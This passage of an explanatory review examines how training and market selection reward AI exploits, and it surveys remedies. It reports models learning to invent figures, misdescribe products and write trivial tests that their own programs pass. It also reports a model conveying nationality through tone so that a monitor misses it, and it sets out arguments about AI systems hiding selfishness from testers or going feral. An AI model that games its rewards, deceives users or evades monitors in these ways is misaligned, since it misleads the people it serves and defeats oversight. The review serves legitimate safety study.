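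The table shows the results for text feedback. A model that had gained nothing from training would win 50% of its comparisons with the untrained version. El and Zou call invented figures "disinformation", but the judge looked only for numbers that the source did not contain.

| Task | Model | Wins against untrained version | Harm | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
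| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Invented figures | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Invented figures | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Invented figures | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Invented figures | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist language in the campaign speeches also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. The harms varied in seriousness. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. A post about a bombing said 80 people had died, while the article said at least 78.

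The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look steeper than these figures do. It reports relative changes, so Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% appears as a 188.6% increase. It also pairs some gains with harms from a different model. For elections, it puts Llama's gain of 4.9 percentage points beside a 22.3% rise in disinformation. The disinformation figure is for Qwen trained with the simpler method, which produced a gain of only 2.4 points.

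The harms do not explain most of the success, at least in sales. Llama's trained version misrepresented the product in 2.6% of its pitches. Even if all of those pitches won and honest replacements would have lost, replacing them would only reduce its win rate from 55.9% to 53.3%. In a small check by hand, the judge missed two of the ten misrepresentations, too few to change the conclusion. Most of the gain must have come from honest pitches that the audience found more appealing. Under the simpler method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43% with almost no gain in sales.

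Some of the changes may also be due to chance. The rise in Qwen's misrepresentation under text feedback amounts to about four more pitches in 1,024. El and Zou repeated the whole study with a second audience, which they described only by age, sex, education, income and type of area. The untrained models had learned from neither audience, yet the share of their social media posts with invented figures differed between the first study and the second, from 1.66% to 2.70% for Qwen and from 7.78% to 5.86% for Llama. Llama's apparent improvement after training, from 7.78% to 5.53%, is hardly larger than the difference between its two untrained results. Qwen's deterioration on social media is more convincing, since its rate reached 4.79% after text feedback with both audiences.

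Across both models, both training methods and all five harms, the rate of harm increased in 18 of 20 comparisons with the first audience and 13 of 20 with the second. Misrepresentation and populist language rose consistently, while changes in the other harms depended on the audience. Training for approval therefore often increased harm in these tasks, but not reliably, and most of the increases were small in absolute terms.

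The gain in sales seems to carry over to real people. In an online survey covering 49 products, 38 people compared Llama's pitches from before and after training. They preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. But they were not spending their own money and could not check the pitches against a real product. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading, so the survey provides little evidence about whether deception increases sales.

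El and Zou point out that real users may know enough to penalise invented facts, which could reduce the harm. But people may increasingly leave their shopping to AI assistants. Sellers would then compete to be chosen by language models, much as they did in the experiment.

### The best of many entries

Leaderboards influence which models customers try. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into ratings. A model rated d points above another should win the vote with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is 64% for a lead of 100 points.

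*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. Chatbot Arena's Bradley–Terry calculation assumes an unbiased sample of results, so it does not correct for the scores that companies withhold.

Testing several versions and publishing only the best score inflates the rating even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured rating differs from the true one by a random error, whose typical size is the standard error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest rating among 10 equally good versions will on average be 1.5 standard errors too high, and the highest among 27 will be 2.0 too high. A rating from 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of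 about 6 points, so the highest of 27 would be about 12 points too high on average.

A twelve-point lead is small, but it can change the ranking. If a developer enters the highest-scoring of 27 equally good models and a rival enters a single model of the same quality, each of the 28 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the rival has only a 1 in 28 chance of coming out ahead. A developer that picks a lucky model in its own tests does no worse than if it had picked at random, but on a public leaderboard it can take customers from a competitor through the same luck.

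In simulations, *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. Random error alone is probably not enough to explain this gain. If scores are normally distributed, the gain requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and voting error alone would be that large only if each rating were based on about 30 votes. The simulated variants presumably also differed in how much voters liked them. The researchers then entered several private variants on the real leaderboard and found that a company can gain an advantage even when its variants are identical or nearly identical.

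Further votes on the published model will gradually correct a score that was high by chance, but not one that was high because voters preferred that version's answers. Those answers may be better, or they may only look better to someone who reads two quickly without checking either. Private testing on the leaderboard favours both kinds of version equally, and a company that tests more versions is more likely to find one of either kind.

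### Populations that alignment tests select

Before a release, developers run alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as they intend. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Jonathan Eicher simulated how such tests select among a population of models, without using any actual language models. Each simulated model is a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers, a signal that raises or lowers the model's test score and a true value that represents the belief's effect on the world. A model's score, F, is an average of the signals from the beliefs that the test questions activate. The model's chance of leaving copies in the next generation is proportional to e^(βF), where β sets the strength of selection.

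A belief counts as deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative. Nothing in the simulation lies or hides anything. If signal and true value are normally distributed around zero with a correlation of ρ, the starting share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

The formula has a geometric explanation. When two independent normal variables with equal spread are plotted against each other, the points spread evenly in all directions, so the share of points in a wedge is its angle divided by 360 degrees. With no correlation, deceptive beliefs fill a quarter of the circle. A correlation of ρ narrows their wedge to the angle whose cosine is ρ. At ρ = 0.8, this is about 37 degrees, so about 10% of beliefs are deceptive.

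When the correlation between signal and true value is 0.8, 10% of beliefs are deceptive. That correlation would be very good for a test of something as vague as a model's effect on the world. Half of all beliefs have a positive signal, and deceptive beliefs make up a fifth of these. Selection shifts the population towards beliefs with a positive signal. When signal and true value were unrelated, the deceptive share rose from 25% to an average of 35%. Stronger selection made the population settle faster but hardly changed where it settled, because models could only copy the sets of beliefs that were there at the start.

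In another version, Eicher drew the beliefs from three clusters: benign beliefs with high signals and high true values, neutral beliefs that were low on both, and deceptive beliefs with high signals and negative true values. The deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs at the start, and deceptive beliefs made up 32% at the end. This comparison overstates the rise, because the 32% includes every belief with a positive signal and a negative true value. Some beliefs in the neutral cluster, whose average true value was just above zero, already met that definition at the start.

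Adding mutation, which replaced some inherited beliefs with random new ones, gave selection more variation to act on. Under the strongest selection, the average score reached 0.96, compared with 0.70 without mutation. Average true value did not improve, and with mutation it was slightly lower under the strongest selection (−0.083) than under the weakest (−0.058).

Eicher also tried to reduce deception by changing the tests. Replacing questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered average true value when it was the only change. Improving the evaluators by steadily raising the correlation between signal and true value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining both changes with mutation worked best, reducing the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raising true value while scores stayed about the same. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs,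 so it is unclear whether the improvement needed all three.

A simulation without language models can show consequences of its assumptions that few people would guess, such as that a fifth of the beliefs a test favours could be harmful even when the test has a correlation of 0.8 with true value. It cannot show how common such cases are, because Eicher chose the correlation, ρ, and did not measure it for any real test. The success of better evaluators is also partly built into the simulation, because Eicher could raise ρ directly. Real evaluators would first have to find out a model's true value, and they use tests because they cannot observe it.

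### Wild evolution and domestication

Hendrycks draws a much larger conclusion from similar premises. He argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and that competition pushes companies and governments to hand decisions to whichever agents get the best results. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes perform better. An agent that a business cannot easily switch off will stay in use longer. These traits would spread even if nobody designed them, and people would lose the control they need to remove them.

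Hendrycks doubts that most of the forces that make animals cooperate would also restrain AI systems. Animals often help relatives or return favours, but AI systems are not our relatives, and very capable ones would have little to gain from our favours. He therefore expects natural selection to produce AI systems that behave selfishly unless people actively prevent it.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks changes his definition of natural selection partway through his argument. Dog breeding also satisfies Lewontin's conditions, because dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing. Lewontin's conditions alone therefore do not predict selfishness. Hendrycks also needs selection to be blind, meaning that nobody chooses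 what succeeds.

Boudry and Friederich call AI systems domesticated as long as people control which ones get copied. They point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild. They also say that AI development differs from wild evolution because companies borrow ideas from their rivals, which mixes the lines of descent, and because engineers can redesign a system in one large step. But they consider the deliberate choice of what to keep the most important difference.

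A domesticated system is not necessarily safe. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army might select AI systems for lethality. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that it could be extremely dangerous if AI systems "went feral" and began to copy themselves and compete for resources without human supervision.

One objection to the comparison with domestication is that a capable AI system might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the system is already selfish, when selection was supposed to explain how it became so. That explanation requires each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last without provoking an effective response from developers, and Boudry and Friederich know of no convincing reason to expect that.

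This is a reasonable reply to a claim about selfish motives, but it is much weaker against exploits, which need no motive. OpenAI's staff chose to release the sycophantic version of GPT-4o partly because its measured results were good. El and Zou controlled every step of their models' training, so those models were as domesticated as possible. Qwen still came to invent more figures, because the researchers let an audience choose the messages without checking them.

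Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that breeders can act "only on external and visible characters". Similarly, developers can select against a trait only if they can detect it, and they will do so only if they have a reason to. Boudry and Friederich disagree with Hendrycks mainly about whether both conditions will continue to hold as competition increases. Hendrycks expects competition to favour systems that are harder to understand, and to make people less willing to reject profitable systems. Boudry and Friederich expect testing, regulation and customers' preferences to keep selecting against selfish systems.

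Competition may select against some traits more than others. Customers would soon reject an assistant that openly defied them, but they may never notice a false figure in a long report. Developers' controls are also uneven. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's service rejected training on campaign speeches as unsafe but allowed training on sales pitches and social media posts.

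Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that the inner workings of modern AI systems are hard to understand. They reply that people bred useful plants and animals for thousands of years without understanding genes, although this sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. The comparison is only partly reassuring because an AI system, unlike a potato, may behave differently when it is being tested.

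### When exploits lose customers

Competition can also make a technology safer. Boudry and Friederich give the example of airlines, which investigate accidents thoroughly and publish their safety records because passengers care about safety. In 1988, a bomb destroyed a Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie, which exposed serious failures in the airline's security. The legal settlements contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Their other example is nuclear power, where reactors became safer over the decades, although early critics had expected competition to produce cheap and dangerous ones.

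Neither industry shows what competition does on its own, because regulators set strict standards for both. Boudry and Friederich accept this, and say that the outcome depends on regulation and liability as well as what customers want.

Repeat business can reverse the pressure towards an exploit. Suppose an honest sales pitch persuades 50 of every 100 visitors to buy and a misleading one persuades 56. Each sale earns $10 immediately, and a satisfied customer brings another $40 in later profit. The honest pitch is then worth $2,500 per 100 visitors. The misleading one is worth $2,800 if nobody discovers the deception, but the seller loses $40 for each buyer who discovers it and does not return. If more than about 13% of buyers are lost this way, the misleading pitch earns less than the honest one.

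Later losses affect which pitch a seller keeps only if the seller measures them. A company that compares first-week sales will keep the misleading pitch ($560) over the honest one ($500), even if half of the buyers will later discover the deception and leave. In that case, its total profit would be $1,680 instead of $2,500. A competitor that tracked customers for a year would choose the honest pitch and could eventually win the market, but only if the first company's customers had time to discover the deception and could switch to another seller.

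If customers buy only once, those who discover they were misled cost the seller nothing unless they warn others or go to court. The misleading pitch then earns an extra $60 per 100 visitors. If one misled buyer in a thousand wins $2,000 in compensation, the expected cost is $112, which makes the honest pitch more profitable even without repeat purchases. Liability has this effect only if somebody can prove what the system did and the court holds the seller responsible.

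Reputation and repeat custom also discourage exploits only when the victim is the customer. An aircraft crash harms the airline's own passengers. When an AI system writes a campaign speech with invented figures, it misleads the voters, but its customer is the candidate. If the speech wins votes, the candidate has good reason to use the system again, so repeat custom strengthens the pressure towards the exploit. El and Zou observe that the public usually bears such harm, and that a company may have to take responsibility for it only if a court finds it liable.

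AI's wide range of uses creates a further difficulty. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in far more ways. Boudry and Friederich reply that wide use also brings more testing and rules, and therefore more selection against unwanted traits. That helps with harms that somebody has thought to test for, but OpenAI had no test for GPT-4o's sycophancy.

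## Ways to weaken the pressure

A developer can reduce what a system gains from an exploit by measuring quality better or by giving the measured score less influence over what survives. Developers can also prevent a system from benefiting when it changes the people and data that determine its score. Some small remedies are already in use. Cursor corrected its rewards by hand, and inoculation prompting limits what else a model learns from an exploit. Researchers have tested most of the more general methods only in simulations.

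### Repairing a reward

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out two assumptions behind the use of reward models: that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that people usually find it easier to judge a result than to produce it. Reward repair relies less on the first assumption because it starts with a proxy that is already partly right.

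*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) treats the true reward as the proxy reward plus an unknown correction. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent controls self-driving cars near a motorway entrance, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. The agent learns to block the entrance, which keeps the traffic already on the motorway moving fast.

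To repair the proxy, a judge compares recordings of this agent with recordings of a reference policy, which here imitates human drivers. A neural network learns a correction that makes the reward match the judge's comparisons. The agent then trains on the corrected reward, and the cycle repeats.

A single comparison doesn't determine how to correct the proxy, since either raising the reward for ordinary driving or lowering the reward for blocking the entrance would fix the ranking. The method favours lowering rewards, because most reward hacking comes from a proxy that rewards something too highly. It also avoids changing rewards where the proxy already agrees with the judge. Without these two preferences, repair was less stable and produced worse agents in all four environments (driving, lockdown policy, insulin doses and a toy gardening task).

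Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared repair with four other ways of learning from the same kind of feedback, running each method nine times. In three environments, repair significantly outperformed every alternative at some point, and in the traffic task it did about as well as the best alternative. No alternative significantly outperformed repair in any environment once the comparisons had begun.

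The judge in these experiments was a program that knew the true reward and made occasional mistakes. In the gardening task, performance fell when the researchers doubled the noise in the judge's choices, so that a comparison it would have got right 90% of the time came out right only 75%. Repair also failed there when the initial proxy was random. In the insulin task, training the agent on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair eventually made it worse. A repair covers only the exploits that appeared in the comparisons, and further optimisation can lead the agent to others.

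### Feedback after the consequences

Even a careful judge can't penalise a fault that hasn't appeared yet. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore use a language model to simulate what happens next, and show the evaluator the result before collecting feedback. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

Their main experiment used a shopping chatbot. The customer needed a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, but only the chatbot could see which features the three products had. The customer's true utility was −1 for buying a product without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. For buying a product with the feature, it was the lowest price of any product with that feature divided by the price paid.

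When simulated customers rated a chatbot immediately after the conversation, it learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Its ratings rose during training while true utility fell below zero. When customers first learned whether the purchase met their requirement and then rated the chatbot, both ratings and utility rose.

Even an imperfect simulation can remove the incentive to exaggerate, because its result depends on what the customer bought, not on how the chatbot described the product. However, an inaccurate simulation can still reward bad advice.

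Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios, with half of the people using each version.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before outcome (1–5) | Rating after outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome are almost identical, so an A/B test based on immediate approval would have given no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters, at least for purchases with a clear requirement. But the purchases were imaginary, the participants chose among prepared questions and answers, and a language model supplied all the ratings used in training.

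Ratings given in hindsight can miss the harm done when people decide not to act. Participants who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating, so they could not use it to penalise a chatbot that had talked them out of a good purchase. The filtered booking assistant described earlier learned to discourage bookings in this way. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of consequences. A company could wait for the real consequences, but a model on Cursor's five-hour cycle would go through more than a hundred versions in a month of waiting.

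### Limits on optimisation

If a measure cannot be improved further, a developer can optimise it less, for example with the penalty described earlier, which discourages moving too far from a reference model. In the four environments above, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the true reward to choose the penalty's strength and distance measure, which a real developer could not do. Reward repair still did better than the penalty, because the reference policies were not good enough to be worth staying close to.

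Early stopping limits optimisation by ending training before the proxy and the true reward diverge. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) represents a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, and a reward as a direction. The angle between two rewards measures how much they differ.

Suppose the true reward lies within 30 degrees of the proxy. A training step within 60 degrees of the proxy is then within 90 degrees of the true reward and cannot reduce it. Training initially moves almost directly along the proxy, but it changes direction when it reaches the limits of what any policy can do. The developer should therefore stop when the angle between the training step and the proxy exceeds 60 degrees.

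In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, early stopping always prevented the true reward from falling, but it sacrificed 10% to 44% of the reward on average. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3% of experiments, so a developer would often give up reward to prevent a fall that would not have happened. The developer also needs to know how far the proxy could be from the true reward, which is hard to determine for something like helpfulness.

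Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit, called quantilisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces it with the example of a system that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts with a trusted distribution, such as the actions that careful people take. It ranks these actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q. In the notation of *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), the cut-off is the lowest score M for which

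P(score > M) ≤ q

Apart from ties at the cut-off M, every action above it becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every action below it becomes impossible. The probability of a harmful action can therefore rise by a factor of at most 1/q. If one trusted action in 10,000 is a harmful exploit, choosing from the top 10% could raise the risk to at most one in 1,000, and choosing from the top 0.1% could raise it to one in ten.

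Choosing from the top 10% of actions is safer than choosing from the top 0.1%, but it lowers the average score. If scores are normally distributed, the average action in the top 10% scores about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 3.4 for the top 0.1%, so the safer setting gives up roughly half of the gain.

The bound applies to a single choice. A developer who keeps the better half of a population can at most double an exploit's share in one round, but ten such rounds could multiply it by up to 1,024. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises further problems. It is unclear where a trusted distribution would come from or how to choose an acceptable risk. Lowering q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. An agent that uses quantilisation also has no particular reason to build the same limit into its successors.

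### Blocking a path of influence

The remedies so far change the score or how hard the system pursues it. Another remedy keeps the score but withholds credit for some of the ways of raising it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies this to "delicate" parts of the environment, such as a reader's political beliefs. The right reward for these parts is hard to specify, and deliberate influence could easily harm them.

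A recommended article can lead to clicks along two causal paths:

article shown → click this week

article shown → reader's interests → click next week

Ordinary long-term training gives the recommender credit for both. A path-specific objective keeps the first path and blocks the second by calculating next week's clicks as if the reader's interests had developed in some default way, for example under random recommendations.

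Suppose article A draws 32 clicks per 100 readers this week and a similar article draws 32 next week. Article B draws 30 this week, but it narrows readers' interests so much that a similar article draws 45 next week. If all clicks count, B scores higher, by 75 to 64. If readers' interests would have stayed the same by default, B scores 60 under the path-specific objective and A scores higher with 64.

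The recommender can still respond when interests change for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream. The short route earns a reward of 10 and the long route earns 1, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective gets no credit for clearing the route, so it goes the long way. If the person had already fallen in by accident, it would take the short route.

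Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on the simulated news site of Krueger and colleagues, where an outer loop copies the most accurate recommenders. They calculated the score used for copying as if readers' interests had followed a default course. Across 100 runs, readers' interests changed less, accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping also reduced the change in interests at first, but increased it by the end.

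Some change remained, as it did even when a program chose articles at random. The method therefore protects people only if a recommender's accidental influence is mild. The developer also needs a good model of what would have happened by default, since experiments alone generally cannot separate the two paths over more than one step. A company that earns money from next week's clicks would also have to accept a score that ignores some of them.

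### Rewarding one step at a time

An agent that works in several steps can use an early step to weaken the check on a later one. MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, removes the reward for doing so. As Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe it, training gives each action credit only for its own step:

credit for an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

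The overseer bases its approval on how useful it expects the action to be later. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for writing valid and correct tests, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning also gave the test-writing step credit for the program's success. The model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem.

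MONA used the same rewards but did not pass the later one back to the test-writing step. Its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on good tests that the researchers had kept out of training. This pattern held across ten runs of each method. The set-up was artificial in one respect, since the researchers prompted the model to program badly so that training would have something to improve.

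MONA fails if approval depends on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues had a model summarise loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan from its summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more harshly than an otherwise identical Welsh applicant's. With MONA, the model stopped doing this and scored about as well as is possible without using nationality. But when approval was based on the decisions a frozen model made after reading the summaries, the model being trained again conveyed nationality through its tone.

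Hindsight and MONA suit different situations, although Farquhar and colleagues' warning against feedback based on outcomes seems to contradict the case for hindsight. Hindsight is safer when the outcome is a fact the system cannot influence, and MONA is more useful when the system could tamper with the outcome. A shopping chatbot cannot change a television's resolution by describing it differently, but the loan summary directly shaped the decision that determined its approval.

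MONA does not prevent exploits that need only one step, such as flattering a user or writing a program that prints the expected answers. It also rules out good strategies that the overseer does not understand. For these reasons, the researchers do not recommend it for current systems, where they consider better monitoring sufficient. Its protection might also disappear if a developer trained several models with MONA and kept the one with the highest total reward. In tests by Krueger and colleagues, an outer loop of this kind restored hidden incentives, but nobody appears to have tested one with MONA.

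### Measures kept out of selection

The loan experiment also shows the value of a separate check. A monitor that read the summaries for mentions of nationality recorded almost no violations with either kind of training. The researchers found the exploit with a check that neither model had trained against. They changed only the applicant's nationality, which did not affect the correct decision. The score of the model with ordinary training fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

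The model's use of a coded tone shows that a monitor can miss an exploit, but not that training against the monitor caused the evasion. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, and it still used the coded tone. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

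A held-out measure loses value once releases depend on it, even if no model trains on it directly. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate models contain an exploit, and a held-out test detects 16 of them. The developer retrains these 16 until they pass. Each attempt has a 50% chance of removing the exploit, a 10% chance of changing it into a form the test cannot detect, and a 40% chance of leaving it unchanged.

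When every model passes, about 13 of the 16 will be free of the exploit and 3 will contain a hidden version. Together with the 4 that the test missed at the start, that leaves about 7 exploiting models in 100, down from 20. The test was useful, but it originally caught 80% of exploiting models and now catches none of those that remain, so the perfect pass rate does not prove that the models are safe.

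Tests lose value more slowly if the developer writes new ones for each release and does not use the failures as training examples. The developer can also keep one measure sealed until after the release decision, then use it to check how many exploits the release tests missed. The result comes too late to stop that release. If the developer starts to delay releases because of the measure, it becomes another release test and begins to lose value in the same way.

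### Audits and liability

An outside auditor can keep a test hidden from the developer, and has less reason to overlook a profitable exploit. Auditors need access to ordinary use as well as to benchmarks. If a chatbot behaves harmfully with 2% of its users, a random sample of 149 users has a 95% chance of including at least one affected user. If it behaves harmfully with only one user in a thousand, the auditor needs a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. The auditor must also recognise the harm, which may require knowing what happened to the user afterwards.

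Auditors also face selection pressure when companies choose and pay them, because those who find fewer problems may win more business. Assigning auditors at random would reduce this pressure. Letting them publish their results without the company's approval would also help. METR needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue the operator for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

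A/B tests that count messages would probably favour dropping the break reminder. If dropping it earns a company an extra $5 per young user, and one such user in a thousand wins the minimum $1,000, the expected cost is $1 per user and the company still gains. The company would save money by keeping the reminder if more than one user in 200 won, or if courts awarded large enough sums. A missing reminder is easy to prove, but it would be hard to prove that a chatbot had gradually become more flattering. The law also does not prohibit training a chatbot for engagement.

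From July 2027, operators must also report how often they referred users to crisis services. That number could fall because fewer users are in crisis or because the chatbot recognises fewer of those who are. Liability can also discourage companies from looking for harm unless the law requires them to look, since their findings could become evidence against them.

### The loops each remedy can reach

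Most of these remedies change how systems are trained, and few affect the choices that customers and other agents make. In the table, "no known test" means that the remedy could plausibly affect the loop, but there is no known published test of its effect on that loop.

| Remedy | Training | User feedback | Spread between agents | Market competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward repair | Tested in four simulations | Manual fixes at Cursor, no controlled test | No known test | Out of reach |
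| Hindsight feedback | Tested with simulated ratings, then on 200 people | No known test in repeated retraining | No known test | No known test |
| Penalties and early stopping | Tested, at a cost in performance | No known test over repeated releases | Out of reach, since weights stay fixed | Out of reach |
| Quantilisation | Mathematical bound for a single choice | No known test | No known test | Out of reach |
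| Path-specific objectives | Tested in a toy problem | Tested on simulated readers | No known test | Out of reach |
| MONA | Tested in three small environments | No known test | No known test | Out of reach |
| Held-out measures | Exposed exploits in experiments | Can block a release, no controlled test | Code review blocked most hacks in tests | No known test |
| Audits and liability | Indirect, no known test | Indirect, no known test | No known test | Direct, but no controlled test for AI |
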